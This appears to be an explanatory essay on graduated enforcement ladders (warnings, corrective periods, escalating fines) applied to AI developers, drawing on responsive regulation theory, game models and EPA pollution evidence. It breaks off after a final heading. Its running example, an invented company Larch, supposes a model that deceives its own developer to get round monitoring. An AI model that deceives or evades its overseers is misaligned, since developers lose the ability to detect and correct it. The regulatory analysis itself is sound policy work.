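# Graduated enforcement for AI developers: warnings, corrective periods, escalating sanctions and their effect on safety culture

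## What is a graduated enforcement ladder, and what is safety culture?

A graduated enforcement ladder is an ordered set of responses a regulator can use when a firm breaks a rule. The responses range from advice to the most severe sanction the law allows, often a ban on selling the product or on operating at all. A regulator normally starts with the mildest response and escalates only if the firm fails to fix the problem. Inspectors have long worked this way in mines, factories and nursing homes, and legislators have begun to write similar steps into AI law.

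Regulators who use such a ladder usually want the firm not only to fix the violation but also to take safety more seriously afterwards, including in matters that no inspector will check. They hope to change its safety culture, meaning the shared values and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as speed or revenue.

### One missed report, six steps

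Take an invented company, Larch, that sells access to an AI model over the internet. The law gives Larch 15 days to report any critical safety incident to the state. California imposes a duty like this, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in an online archive of AI laws, lists the events that count. One is a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Larch's engineers discover exactly this in March. Nobody files a report, and in April an employee tips off the regulator. (The steps Larch now faces are a composite, not California's own.)

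The regulator begins with advice. An official calls, explains the duty and asks for the report. This takes some of Larch's staff time and a few hours of the regulator's. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), charges nothing for spoken or written advice at this stage, according to HSE's *What is fee for intervention?*

When Larch fails to send the report it promised, the regulator issues a written warning that names the rule and the breach. The warning carries little penalty in itself, but it goes on file, and Larch can no longer plead ignorance. Some regulators also start charging for their time at this stage. Britain's HSE does so once an inspector formally notifies a firm of a serious breach, at a rate of £188 an hour as of April 2026. Forty hours would come to £7,520, a noticeable sum for a small builder but not for a large AI company.

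The next step is a corrective window, a set period in which a firm can fix a violation to avoid or reduce the penalty. The term in US statutes is "cure period". Larch might have 30 days to file the overdue report and build a system that would catch the next incident. That takes engineers off other work and is probably Larch's first real expense. The regulator needs someone competent to judge whether the repair is genuine. During the window, the public bears whatever risk the fault creates.

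If Larch has done nothing by the end of the corrective period, the regulator moves to a fine. The regulator then has to prove the violation, and Larch can contest it, so costs rise sharply for both. They rise most where the only formal penalty is a criminal one. *Regulatory Justice*, Macrory's 2006 review of sanctions for the British government, found prosecution so slow and expensive that regulators took no action on some known breaches, a gap known as the "compliance deficit". Macrory's remedies included fines that a regulator could impose without going to a criminal court.

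Under a binding order, Larch loses control of its own schedule rather than money. For example, the regulator might order the company to stop using the model internally until the monitoring works. To write that order well, officials must understand Larch's systems almost as well as Larch does, and they will take the blame if the order is pointless or harmful.

The last step is withdrawal of the product. Larch loses its revenue from the model, and customers lose the services they built on it. The regulator can expect a lawsuit and angry calls from politicians. Larch could have stopped the escalation at any earlier point by filing the report and repairing its system.

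### The pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite gave the idea its standard form in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Braithwaite had interviewed executives and watched inspectors at work in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, and had sketched a first version in an earlier book. The two were responding to a stale debate between people who thought firms obey only under threat and people who thought gentle persuasion was enough. Under their theory, responsive regulation, a regulator should start with persuasion, then escalate or relent depending on how the firm responds.

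They drew it as a triangle cut into six layers. Persuasion is the wide base. Above it, in order, are the warning letter, the civil fine, criminal prosecution, and the temporary shutdown of a plant or suspension of its licence, with permanent loss of the licence at the top. The area of each layer represents its share of all enforcement activity, so the wide base represents a prediction that most cases will end with persuasion. "Ladder" and "pyramid" mean much the same thing here. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes enforcement pyramids as "sanction ladders" on which coercion comes last.

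Ayres and Braithwaite cared less about which sanctions went into the layers than about having enough of them. They thought their example might suit workplace safety but not banking. An agency whose only sanction is to take a television station off the air can hardly ever use it, and the stations know that. Ayres and Braithwaite also imagined five offences of rising seriousness under a law with only two penalties, both of middling severity. The two mildest offences would go unpunished because either penalty would look outrageous, and the worst offence would be punished too lightly.

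They also predicted that a taller pyramid would have a wider base, meaning that the harsher the final sanction, the more firms would settle early. The argument borrows from game theory and Cold War deterrence. Their evidence in 1992 was thin. A survey of 96 Australian agencies had found a group with enormous powers that they almost never used, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others.

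HSE's enforcement figures have the predicted pyramid shape. Its *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) lists over 13,200 inspections, over 4,400 formal notices and 246 completed prosecutions, or about one prosecution for every 18 notices and every 54 inspections. Fines came to more than £33 million, roughly £140,000 per conviction. Prosecutions and fines were similar a year later, at 250 and £34.5 million, according to a law firm's note, Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026).

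The triangle alone does not prove that an agency escalates cases, though. Serious offences are rarer than minor ones, so an agency that sorted every case by seriousness on the first day and never escalated any would produce the same shape. HSE seems to sort some cases by seriousness and escalate others. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says HSE reserves prosecution for the most serious cases, and the firm's list of these includes deaths, which reflect the gravity of the offence, as well as repeated breaches and persistent poor compliance, which reflect the offender's conduct.

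### A ladder is not a scale of fines

Suppose a rival, Tamarack, misses the same deadline as Larch over the same kind of incident, but files the next morning, apologises and fixes its reporting system. Under a penalty scale, which matches the fine to the gravity of the offence, both companies owe the same amount. Under a ladder, the regulator takes no further action against Tamarack but continues to escalate against Larch.

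Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, insists that the pyramid is "a dynamic model", not a list that assigns minor matters to the base and grave ones to the peak. On this view, regulators should try dialogue first, even with an operator that flouts its duty to run a nuclear plant safely, unless there are compelling reasons not to. Many people will object to that, and the approach depends heavily on the exception for compelling reasons.

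Most actual regimes blend the two. Under Macrory's own principles, a sanction should aim to change the offender's behaviour and also be proportionate to the offence and the harm. The distinction still matters when reading laws and evidence. A statute with three sizes of fine and no steps before them is a scale, even if its sponsors call it graduated. A study showing that bigger fines reduce violations doesn't show whether warning first does any good.

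Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, argues that scholars and officials largely reduced responsive regulation to the pyramid diagram. Braithwaite seems to share the worry. In *Responsive regulation*, an online summary, he treats flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid and warns that money will capture the regulator unless third parties take part. In Larch's case, the third party was the employee who picked up the phone. Lobel (2025), in *The AI Regulatory Pyramid*, instead uses the pyramid to classify AI governance tools from softer to harder.

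Economists distinguish two deterrent effects of a sanction. Specific deterrence is the effect on the later conduct of the firm that received it, and general deterrence is the effect on other firms that learn of it. *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) organises the research on pollution around this distinction. Larch reporting promptly after its fine is an example of specific deterrence, and Tamarack checking its own procedures after reading about that fine is an example of general deterrence. General deterrence needs publicity. Tamarack learns nothing from a private phone call to Larch, so the gentle lower steps, where most cases are supposed to end, can do little for general deterrence unless other firms hear about them.

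### Safety culture, compliance and safety

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. A group of experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before it had a definition, so the group wrote one in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4. INSAG-4 defines safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and their people which ensure that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant receive "the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had dropped the reference to nuclear plants, as the wording in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) shows. Other industries have their own definitions. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body, RSSB, finds no universal definition and lists several, the plainest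 of which is "the way we do things around here".

INSAG-4 divides safety culture into the framework that management sets up and the way staff respond to it. The experts expected every organisation to say it already fitted this description, so they supplied questions that are harder to answer with empty assurances, such as whether people follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. They also held that good practices are not enough when people apply them mechanically, and that managers should not punish staff in a way that encourages them to hide errors. The warning about punishment concerns managers and staff, but it might also apply to regulators and firms.

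Formal compliance, safety culture and actual safety are distinct. Formal compliance means the firm has done what the rule requires, such as filing a report, publishing a document or meeting a deadline. Safety culture is how people inside the firm treat safety when it requires them to give something up. Actual safety is how unlikely the firm's products and operations are to hurt anyone.

Compliance, a good safety culture and a good safety record can each exist without the others. After its fine, Larch might file every report on day 14, drafted by lawyers, while its engineers learn not to write down anything that would trigger one. Its compliance would have improved while its culture got worse. A ten-person laboratory might halt a training run as soon as something looks odd and still miss every filing deadline, because nobody there handles paperwork. A careless company may go years without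 an accident, through luck or because its models are not yet capable of much harm. INSAG-4 treats a plant's safety record as a reflection of its culture only "in the long term", and the leading AI companies have not been operating long enough for their records to be read that way.

This makes culture hard to measure, and attempts to do so in AI have mostly measured documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies, and eight of them got 10% or less on risk culture. Anthropic got 50%, partly for promising regular training in information security, and xAI got 50% for saying it may survey its employees. Because these scores rate what a company wrote down, a firm with excellent habits and a terse policy would score lower than one with worse habits and a well-drafted policy.

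The nuclear alternative is on-site inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how IAEA teams visit plants, examine documents and procedures, and try to find out what employees think about risk and how money is spent. The paper proposes similar audits for AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends that auditors check whether a company searches for hidden faults before they cause an incident, not just whether it has a policy.

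Even after a good audit, a firm cannot install a culture at a regulator's request. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) takes up the scholar Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system. On this account, culture determines which actions people regard as legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. A regulator can order Larch to file a report by Friday, but an order cannot make Larch's junior engineers feel free to stop a launch.

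### Three terms from AI

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies. California's is 10^26 operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Computation is a rough measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above that threshold. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year. These definitions may change, since the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out a yearly review of them, with the first due by January 2027.

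The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Withdrawal can be the top step of Larch's ladder because Larch runs its model on its own computers and can switch it off. Once the parameters are public, copies sit on machines that neither the developer nor the regulator controls, so withdrawing the model has little effect.

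In the findings that open the statute, as AGORA reproduces them, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need a separate law.

We need to know whether moving a company like Larch up the enforcement ladder changes its safety culture or only its paperwork. We also need to know how much safety is lost when the law is more lenient with small developers or exempts them.

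## Why might it work to warn first and punish later?

The simplest economic account of enforcement leaves no room for warnings. A firm compares what compliance costs with what it can expect to pay for a violation. Call the cost of compliance c, the probability that the regulator detects a violation p, and the fine F. The firm complies when

p × F ≥ c

Suppose compliance costs 10, the regulator catches one violation in five, and the fine is 20. The expected fine is then 4, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the firm violates. The regulator can respond by inspecting more or fining more, but a warning is a detected violation with a fine of zero, so each warning issued in place of a fine makes violating cheaper.

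Real firms do not behave as this condition predicts. Friesen (2001) observes in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* that most people who study environmental rules think compliance is high, even though inspections are infrequent and fines are small. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, a label that *The Harrington Paradox Squared* traces to a 1988 paper by Winston Harrington. Some firms no doubt comply because they are honest or care about their reputation, but even an entirely selfish firm may comply if it expects to deal with the same regulator again.

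### Scholz's repeated game

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) starts from two air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions by more than the legally required equipment would have, at much lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest legal device and ran it badly. Scholz put rough annual figures on these two outcomes and imagined two more, in which one side cooperates and the other takes advantage.

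| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces the letter of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm will evade and the agency will be strict. The firm saves $1 million by evading whatever the agency does, and the agency gets 25 more tons by being strict whatever the firm does. They therefore end up in the bottom right of the table, although both would prefer the top left. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

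Now suppose they meet every year and the agency plays tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, then each year is strict with any firm that cheated the year before and flexible with the rest. A firm that cheats once saves $1 million this year. Next year it faces strict enforcement and pays $4 million instead of $2 million, even if it complies again. Cheating therefore leaves a firm worse off if it values next year's dollar at more than 50 cents today.

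That valuation is the firm's discount factor. Scholz put it at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, above the 0.5 that cooperation needs here. At 0.8, a firm that always cooperates pays $10 million in present value over its whole future, compared with $11.7 million for a firm that cheats every other year and $13 million for one that always cheats.

The agency's flexibility matters as much as its threats. In another of Scholz's examples, firms cooperate only if their discount factor is above 0.67. If the agency lets cooperative firms reach the same goal by methods that are 10% cheaper, the threshold falls to 0.23. If it instead asks for more in exchange for leniency, raising its standard of good behaviour in a way that adds $150 to a compliance bill of $9,400, the threshold rises to 0.92 and few firms will find cooperation worthwhile.

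Scholz thought cooperation was most valuable where nobody can write down in advance exactly what a firm should do. AI safety seems to fit that description. A rule can require Larch to report an incident within 15 days, but it can't yet specify how Larch's engineers should build monitoring that a deceptive model won't evade.

### Why the top of the pyramid matters at the bottom

Ayres and Braithwaite adopted Scholz's argument and added that a severe final sanction makes early persuasion credible. An official who phones Larch to ask for a report has little to threaten it with that day, but Larch listens because the sanctions could escalate if it keeps refusing.

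Larch's incentive to heed a warning depends on how likely the regulator is to take each further step. Suppose complying costs Larch 10 a period, losing its product would cost 1,000, and Larch's discount factor is 0.9. Withdrawal comes five steps after the phone call, with one step per period. If the regulator is certain to escalate every time, Larch's expected loss from withdrawal is about 590 in today's terms, far more than the 100 that permanent compliance would cost. If each step has only an even chance of happening, the chance of withdrawal is 1 in 32 and the expected loss falls to about 18. Making the final sanction five times as severe would raise the expected loss only to about 92, which is still less than the cost of compliance.

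Even if escalation is certain, Larch could stall through the early steps and give in just before the last, so the middle steps also need penalties large enough to discourage stalling. In Scholz's model, firms are encouraged to cooperate by the gap between the penalties for cooperative firms and those for evasive ones. Raising penalties for everyone therefore doesn't encourage cooperation, and the regulator must reliably spare the firms that cooperate.

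Regulators can sometimes get companies to comply by making sanctions seem stronger than they are. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Keith Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors. Courts imposed trivial fines, so the inspectors played up the humiliation of a prosecution and acted as if escalation were inevitable. This might not work against a company with good lawyers and a reason to test it.

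Ayres and Braithwaite also favor warning first because Braithwaite's interviews had persuaded him that many managers want to obey the law or do their job well, at least some of the time, and that treating them as cheats destroys this motivation. One nursing home administrator complained that inspectors from a particular agency "always assume the worst". Ayres and Braithwaite add that punishment is more expensive than persuasion, since a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than inspecting mines.

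Scholz quotes an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that about 20% of firms would comply with any rule, 5% would always disobey, and the other 75% would comply as long as the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These figures are one official's impressions, not measurements. If they are roughly right, a regulator that starts with punishment treats 95% of firms like the 5% that always disobey, but the 75% will eventually stop complying if the regulator never punishes anyone.

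### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, a regulator has few inspectors and a legal limit on fines. It sorts firms by their record into a group in good standing and a watched group. It rarely inspects firms in good standing, and if it catches one violating, it issues a warning and moves the firm to the watched group. It inspects watched firms more often and imposes the full fine for violations. A watched firm that passes an inspection has some chance of returning to good standing.

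Return to the firm whose compliance costs 10, with a maximum fine of 20 and a discount factor of 0.9. If the regulator gives every firm a 0.2 chance of inspection each period, the expected fine is 4 and nobody complies. The regulator could instead split the firms like this:

| | In good standing | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection per period | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Penalty for a violation | Warning and a move to the watched group | Fine of 20 |
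| Expected fine per period | 0 | 8 |
| Way out | None needed | Half of those that pass an inspection return to good standing |
| Best choice for the firm | Violate | Comply |
| Share of firms at any time | Two thirds | One third |

Watched firms comply, even though complying costs 10 and the expected fine is only 8, because compliance can get them off the watch list. A watched firm that always violates stays on the list and pays an average of 8 a period forever, or 80 in today's money. A watched firm that complies pays 10 a period but has a 0.2 chance of release each period (0.4 × 0.5). Once released, it pays nothing until an inspector next catches it, on average ten periods later. Its total future cost, including later spells on the watch list, is about 51 in today's money. Friesen's formula for models of this kind shows that watched firms here would keep complying until the cost reached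 about 15.6, nearly twice the expected fine. Economists call this extra incentive to comply "leverage".

In each period, a tenth of the firms in good standing move to the watched group and a fifth of the watched firms leave it, so the groups stabilize when a third of firms are watched. The average inspection rate is then (2/3 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.2, the same as before. This fits the paradox rather well, because the same inspectors who previously got no compliance now get a third of firms to comply without ever collecting a fine. They collect no fines because the firms that violate are in good standing and the watched firms comply.

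Firms in good standing still violate because a first violation brings only a warning. Changing the rules for the watched group cannot fully prevent this. Friesen shows that sorting firms gives no advantage if the regulator wants every firm to comply all the time. A firm that always complies never joins the watched group, so the threat of joining it has no effect. To make such firms comply, the regulator would have to inspect each of them at a rate of 0.5 and fine the first violation in full, as the simple condition requires.

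The comparison with uniform inspection also makes the scheme look better than it is. The regulator could pick a third of firms at random, inspect them at a rate of 0.5 permanently and never inspect the rest. The selected firms would face an expected fine of 10 and comply, and the average inspection rate across all firms would be only 0.17.

Harrington's scheme adds a way out of the watched group to simple concentration, and this does not depend on warnings. Friesen's scheme moves firms into the watched group at random and lets them leave only by passing an inspection. With the numbers above, the regulator could move one in eight of the unwatched firms into the group each period, inspect each watched firm with probability 0.25, release all that pass, and never inspect anyone else. A third of firms would again comply, with an average inspection rate of about 0.08. So in these models firms comply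 mainly because good behaviour under watch is rewarded, and the free first warning is just one way to fill the watch list. It is easier to defend than Friesen's random selection, since a firm that had done nothing wrong would have good reason to object to being selected.

People respond to these incentives in the predicted direction, but less sharply. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had 114 Purdue University students play firms for real money. In the version closest to the example, compliance cost 200 and the expected fine in the watched group was 150. A player who calculated perfectly would never comply in good standing and always comply when watched. The students complied 11% of the time in good standing and 63% when watched. Cason and Gangadharan explain this departure from the prediction with a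 model in which people usually, but not always, pick the more profitable option. A company with a compliance department may calculate better than a student given 45 minutes, though companies also make mistakes.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington's theory assumes identical firms whose compliance costs the regulator knows, and finds that the results need not hold without those assumptions. AI regulators can hardly know what it costs a developer to monitor a model properly. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a rival explanation of the paradox, in which an agency tolerates violations in some matters in exchange for better compliance in others. On that account, the agency may never punish the violations it tolerates.

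### When the first violation is always free

In these models the regulator decides when to be lenient. A legislature can remove that discretion by guaranteeing a corrective window, so that any firm that fixes its first violation within, say, 30 days of being notified owes no penalty.

For that first violation the deterrence condition becomes p × 0 ≥ c. The fine has dropped out, so raising it has no effect, and no realistic amount of inspection makes up for its absence. A firm saves money by waiting until it is caught. Complying from the start costs 10 a period, or 100 in today's money. Waiting until caught, with a 0.2 chance each period, and complying from then on costs about 64. Even if the regulator inspected every firm in every period, waiting would cost 90, because the firm would still avoid one period of compliance costs.

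A guaranteed window is therefore more forgiving than tit-for-tat. Scholz's cheating firm faces a year of strict enforcement even after it starts complying again, and that penalty makes cheating unprofitable. With a guaranteed window, the same firm would save its $1 million and lose nothing. Scholz's result does not support such a law, although supporters of corrective windows may feel that they are applying the same idea.

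Ayres and Braithwaite discuss a similar problem, taken from Langbein and Kerwin (1985). When enforcement is in practice a negotiation, a firm gains by holding out, because delay postpones its costs and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite answer that firms no longer gain from delay if it leads to heavier penalties and more inspections. But a regulator that guarantees a corrective period can't respond to delay this way in the first round.

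A legislature could make the window discretionary, but the regulator would have limited room for leniency. If it inspects with probability 0.6 and fines 20, the expected fine is 12 and firms comply. If it excuses more than one violator in six, the expected fine falls below 10 and firms stop complying, at least if they consider only the current period.

A regulator could also charge firms for what they saved. Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) forgives punitive penalties for firms that report their own violations but still collects the money they gained by not complying. Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, explains that without this charge a firm could deliberately violate the rules and then confess. The charge works less well against a firm that waits to be caught, since it may never be caught.

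Waiting also becomes less attractive when complying late is expensive. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if late compliance costs more than about 1.6 times as much as early compliance. Some AI safeguards may cost more to add late, if adding them to a finished model means repeating part of the training, but a late report costs no more to write than a punctual one.

Penalizing earlier violations also helps. Cason and Gangadharan describe a 1993 tax experiment by Alm and colleagues, in which people caught cheating could face audits of either later or earlier years. Audits of later years produced less compliance, because people could cheat until the first audit and then report honestly for the next two periods. Regulators often can't check for past pollution that has already washed away. Checking AI developers' past conduct may be easier, provided the law makes them keep records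 of training and testing.

### Does leniency buy disclosure?

Supporters of warnings can fairly reply that regulators detect little by themselves, and that firms that fear punishment hide what they know or avoid finding out. As Pfaff and Sanchirico explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), a firm often has to investigate itself to comply with complicated rules, but what it discovers may be used against it. Larch knew about its deceptive model only because its engineers had looked. If every such discovery led straight to a fine, Larch might save money by investigating less.

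Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how a regulator can reward confession without weakening deterrence. A firm that reports its own violation pays a fixed sum equal to its expected fine if it stayed silent. With a 0.2 chance of detection and a fine of 20, that sum is 4. Confessing leaves the firm no worse off on average, and violating is no more tempting because it still costs 4 on average. The regulator saves the effort of looking for firms that come forward. A firm that dislikes risk is better off paying a certain 4 than risking a fine of 20.

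In this theory, however, a firm that confesses still faces a penalty of 4. If confessing removed the penalty entirely, a firm could break the rules, confess and face no consequence, and deterrence would disappear. Confessing makes sense only because a firm that stays silent has a one in five chance of a penalty of 20. If a firm that is caught can fix the problem without penalty, it gains nothing by coming forward, and loses the periods in which it might have escaped notice. So a corrective window that is open to every firm undermines the disclosure that its supporters hope it will encourage. Limiting the window to firms that report before they are caught avoids this problem.

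The EPA's policy is close to the second kind. According to Stafford, a firm must disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and before the agency announces an inspection, and must normally correct it within 60 days. The violation cannot have caused serious harm, and the same violation cannot have occurred at that site in the previous three years. About 1,500 facilities reported themselves in 2005, when the agency inspected 21,000 and regulated some 1.1 million. Of the disclosures between 2001 and 2005 with a recorded outcome, 97% brought a complete waiver of penalties. But Pfaff and Sanchirico found that most of the violations disclosed in the policy's early years concerned reporting and record-keeping. Firms may have been reporting minor violations and keeping quiet about major ones, or minor violations may simply be more common.

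Firms can also use disclosure as a substitute for compliance. Stafford added self-reporting to Harrington's model, letting firms report accidental violations but not deliberate ones. Watched firms could now return to good standing by reporting an accident. Some firms that had neither checked for accidents nor controlled their pollution began to do both while watched. Others had controlled their pollution while in good standing to stay off the watch list, but stopped once self-reporting gave them a reliable way off it. In her examples, this decline occurred only within a small range of costs, but nobody knows how many real firms fall within that range.

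*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) is more pessimistic. It shows that when deterrence is already weak and harmful conduct makes money, penalty discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance programme can increase harm by making misconduct more profitable. An AI company racing to release a model might well be in that position.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a less formal way in which gentle enforcement brings out information. Inspectors learn more when they are friendly than when they arrive looking for someone to punish. In the American and Australian nursing homes that Braithwaite studied, inspectors rarely finished an inspection without a useful tip from staff. Mine safety directors, too, would take an inspector aside and point to a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. Some of these informants thought they were doing the right thing,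 and some also feared punishment and expected to escape it by helping. An agency that never punished anyone would lose the informants who were motivated by that fear.

### What the models take for granted

All this reasoning requires the firm and the regulator to keep meeting. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a purely profit-seeking firm that meets the regulator only once, such as a foreign company that commits a single customs offence. The discount factor includes the chance of another meeting. Scholz's average company has a discount factor of 0.8, but if it had only a 60% chance of still existing next year, its effective discount factor would be 0.48 and it would gain by cheating. Many AI start-ups may be in that situation.

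Regulators must also have frequent contact with the firms they oversee. Scholz reports that the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites in the early 1980s, while California's dairy inspectorate, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 63.

The regulator has to be able to tell whether a firm has broken the rules. Scholz treats uncertainty about this as delay. If the agency needs two years instead of one to find out what a firm did, the firm's discount factor falls from 0.8 to 0.64. At a little over three years it drops below 0.5, and cooperation in the California example collapses. If the agency responds by permanently blacklisting firms with too many minor breaches, those firms have no reason to reform. Cason and Gangadharan note that if inspectors sometimes wrongly find a violation, every firm eventually ends up on a permanent blacklist.

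The regulator must also stay lenient with firms that cooperate. As more firms cooperate, an agency with a fixed budget has inspectors to spare and may be tempted to send them to the cooperative firms. Scholz shows that this can continue until firms that comply willingly face as much scrutiny as the evaders did at the start. Firms that expect this have good reason to resist together. Public anger after a disaster can have the same effect if it leads an agency to crack down on all firms regardless of their record.

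Fines work only on firms that can pay them. If a watched firm in Harrington's example had assets of 6, a fine of 20 could take only 6 from it, and the highest compliance cost it would accept would fall from 15.6 to about 4.7. Such judgment-proof firms would ignore the watch list unless the regulator could stop them from operating.

Finally, the harm from early violations has to be small enough to tolerate. When a firm fools Scholz's agency for a year, pollution falls by 50 tons less than it should have, and the agency can be strict the next year. In the two-group example, two thirds of firms are in violation at any moment. A regulator might accept that for late paperwork, but it could not for a violation that might do irreversible damage the first time, because retaliation in the next round would come too late.

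## What has escalating enforcement done in environmental law?

American regulators have used escalating enforcement against polluting factories for decades and publish records of their inspections, violations and fines, so pollution offers a good test of the theory against firms' behavior. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) used these records to estimate what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly than others. They estimated that damage from air pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same, and that fines would have to rise by 519% to hold pollution steady.

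### How a plant becomes a high-priority violator

Under the Clean Air Act, regulators classify plants as compliant, violators or high-priority violators. Most are compliant. When an inspection or a plant's own report reveals a violation, the plant becomes a violator, and inspectors visit more often until it has fixed the problem. If the violation is serious or the plant keeps offending, the EPA or a state agency can designate it a high-priority violator. It then faces higher fines, even more inspections and fixed deadlines. It can leave this group only by resolving every outstanding violation, including any too minor to have put it there.

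Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that went through the whole cycle. In 2011, after a period of only low-level violations, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high-priority violator. The next year it had a small release much like its earlier ones, but the regulator doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The fines stayed higher through several more releases, until the refinery had made two separate investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution. It returned to ordinary scrutiny in 2013.

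The table gives quarterly averages for 2007 to 2013, from a 2019 draft by Blundell and colleagues.

| | In compliance | Violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting quarters without one | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a major investment in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

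Fines rise about thirteenfold between the second column and the third because they become both more frequent and larger. Among those fined, violators paid about $22,000 on average and high-priority violators about $68,000.

High-priority violators also invest more often. The higher fines may be the reason, but plants with the worst records also have the most to fix. To separate the two explanations, Blundell and colleagues had to estimate what the same plants would have done under different rules.

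### What if fines did not escalate?

They followed 107,705 plants for up to 27 quarters. They first estimated how regulators treat a plant with a given history, industry and location, including how likely it is to be inspected or fined. In their model, every plant that is out of compliance decides each quarter whether to make a major investment in pollution control. Investing costs money immediately but may spare the plant future fines. In the data, a high-priority violator that had not invested in the previous quarter always kept its status. One that had invested had a 49% chance of returning to compliance, a 26% chance of becoming an ordinary violator and a 25% chance of remaining a high-priority violator. Even a large investment therefore often failed to bring a plant into compliance right away.

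Blundell and colleagues then estimated the costs that best explained when plants invested, letting these costs vary by plant. For nearly 96% of plants, investing was about as burdensome as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000. The equipment probably costs more than that. In the 2019 draft, they compared a similar estimate with survey data on what plants spend on air pollution equipment, and inferred that each dollar of fines might cost a plant close to three dollars, including legal fees and damage to its reputation.

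The cost estimates made it possible to simulate other systems of fines. In two of the simulations, ordinary and high-priority violators pay the same fine if they are in the same industry and region and their violations are likely to do similar harm. In both, the high-priority label carries no cost of its own.

| Average per plant per quarter | Current system | Equal fines, same total | Equal fines, same pollution | Fines for high-priority violators doubled |
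|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that are high-priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Chance of an inspection | 9.4% | 20.5% | 9.9% | 9.3% |
| Fine | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Damage from pollution | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

With equal fines that add up to the same total, plants invest only slightly less often, in 0.47% of quarters instead of 0.54%. The damage comes from a minority of plants that stop cleaning up and accumulate in the high-priority group. These plants find investment unusually expensive or fines unusually easy to bear, and only the prospect of much higher fines gets them to act. When the 2019 draft assumed that all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%. So most of the estimated benefit depends on plants differing in ways the regulator can't see or can't account for when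 setting fines.

Making penalties escalate more steeply helps much less than having them escalate at all. Doubling fines for high-priority violators would raise total fines by 13% but reduce pollution damage by only 3.3%.

Blundell and colleagues also simulated fines equal to the full damage that each violator's extra pollution causes. Pollution damage fell by about 14% compared with the current system, but the average fine was 173 times as high. Escalation therefore lets an agency limit pollution with smaller fines, which is valuable when it faces political pressure, legal caps on penalties and firms that might go bankrupt. An agency that could freely impose very large fines would reduce pollution further by punishing first violations heavily too.

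The margins of error are wide. The 30.8% figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The pollution data came from surveys that the EPA conducts only every three years. Blundell and colleagues also had data only on large investments, so they missed improvements such as better staff training or faster leak repairs.

A more important limitation for this subject is that violations in the model arise by chance, and plants choose whether to invest only after they fall out of compliance. The estimates therefore concern how fast plants clean up once a regulator has found a problem. They can't show whether mild treatment of a first violation encourages plants to be careless beforehand, which is the main weakness of a guaranteed corrective window.

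### A fine makes the neighbours behave

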